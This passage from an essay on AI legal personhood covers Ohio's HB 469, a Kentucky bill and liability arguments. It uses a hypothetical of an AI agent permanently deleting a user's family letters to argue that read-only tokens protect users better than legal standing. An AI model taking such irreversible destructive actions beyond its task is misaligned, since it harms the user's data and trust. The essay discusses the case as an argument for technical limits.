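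Opponents of AI personhood fear that it would mainly protect AI companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) argues that personhood would make developers harder to hold liable, and that courts should apply ordinary product liability to AI systems that people use as tools. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. According to Ehrett, the idea provoked a backlash from technologists and hasn't returned in later resolutions. A-corps and Brensing's holding companies both keep identifiable humans as owners, partly to address the opponents' fear.

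Some US legislators want to rule out AI personhood in advance. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit legal personhood for them. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), it would also bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill would therefore prevent an AI from running an A-corp.

The bill hasn't become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, but no vote. On 9 November, Trau (2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*) reported that the state would probably pass no AI regulation before lawmakers' December deadline, in which case the bill will lapse. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026 that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use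 it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

Neither bill would make a token or a deny rule less effective. A user in Ohio could still give an assistant read-only access to an account, because the user holds the legal rights to it.

### What legal standing would change

Suppose an agent that permanently deleted a user's family letters belonged to an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank. The user could sue the A-corp and perhaps recover some money. If the agent had no legal standing, the user would have to claim from a developer or another company, or bear the loss. The letters would be gone in both cases. If the agent had been given a read-only token, Gmail would have blocked the deletion whether or not the agent had legal standing.

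| | Nothing refuses the deletion | Gmail refuses the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without legal standing | Letters lost; the user may have a claim against a person or company | Letters safe |
| Agent with legal standing and assets | Letters lost; the user may also have a claim against the agent | Letters safe |

Legal standing could make the columns differ only by changing how often an agent attempts a deletion that nothing blocks. An agent that could lose its funds might be more careful, but this would depend on how well penalties deterred it, and penalties wouldn't prevent honest mistakes.

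Legal standing would make more difference for purchases. An agent with its own capacity to make contracts could itself owe the $600 for the printer, and the seller would have to find out whether the agent could pay. A public limit on what the agent could buy would then be a power-conferring rule in the full legal sense, because it would determine what the agent could owe. A seller who ignored the limit might be unable to enforce the contract.
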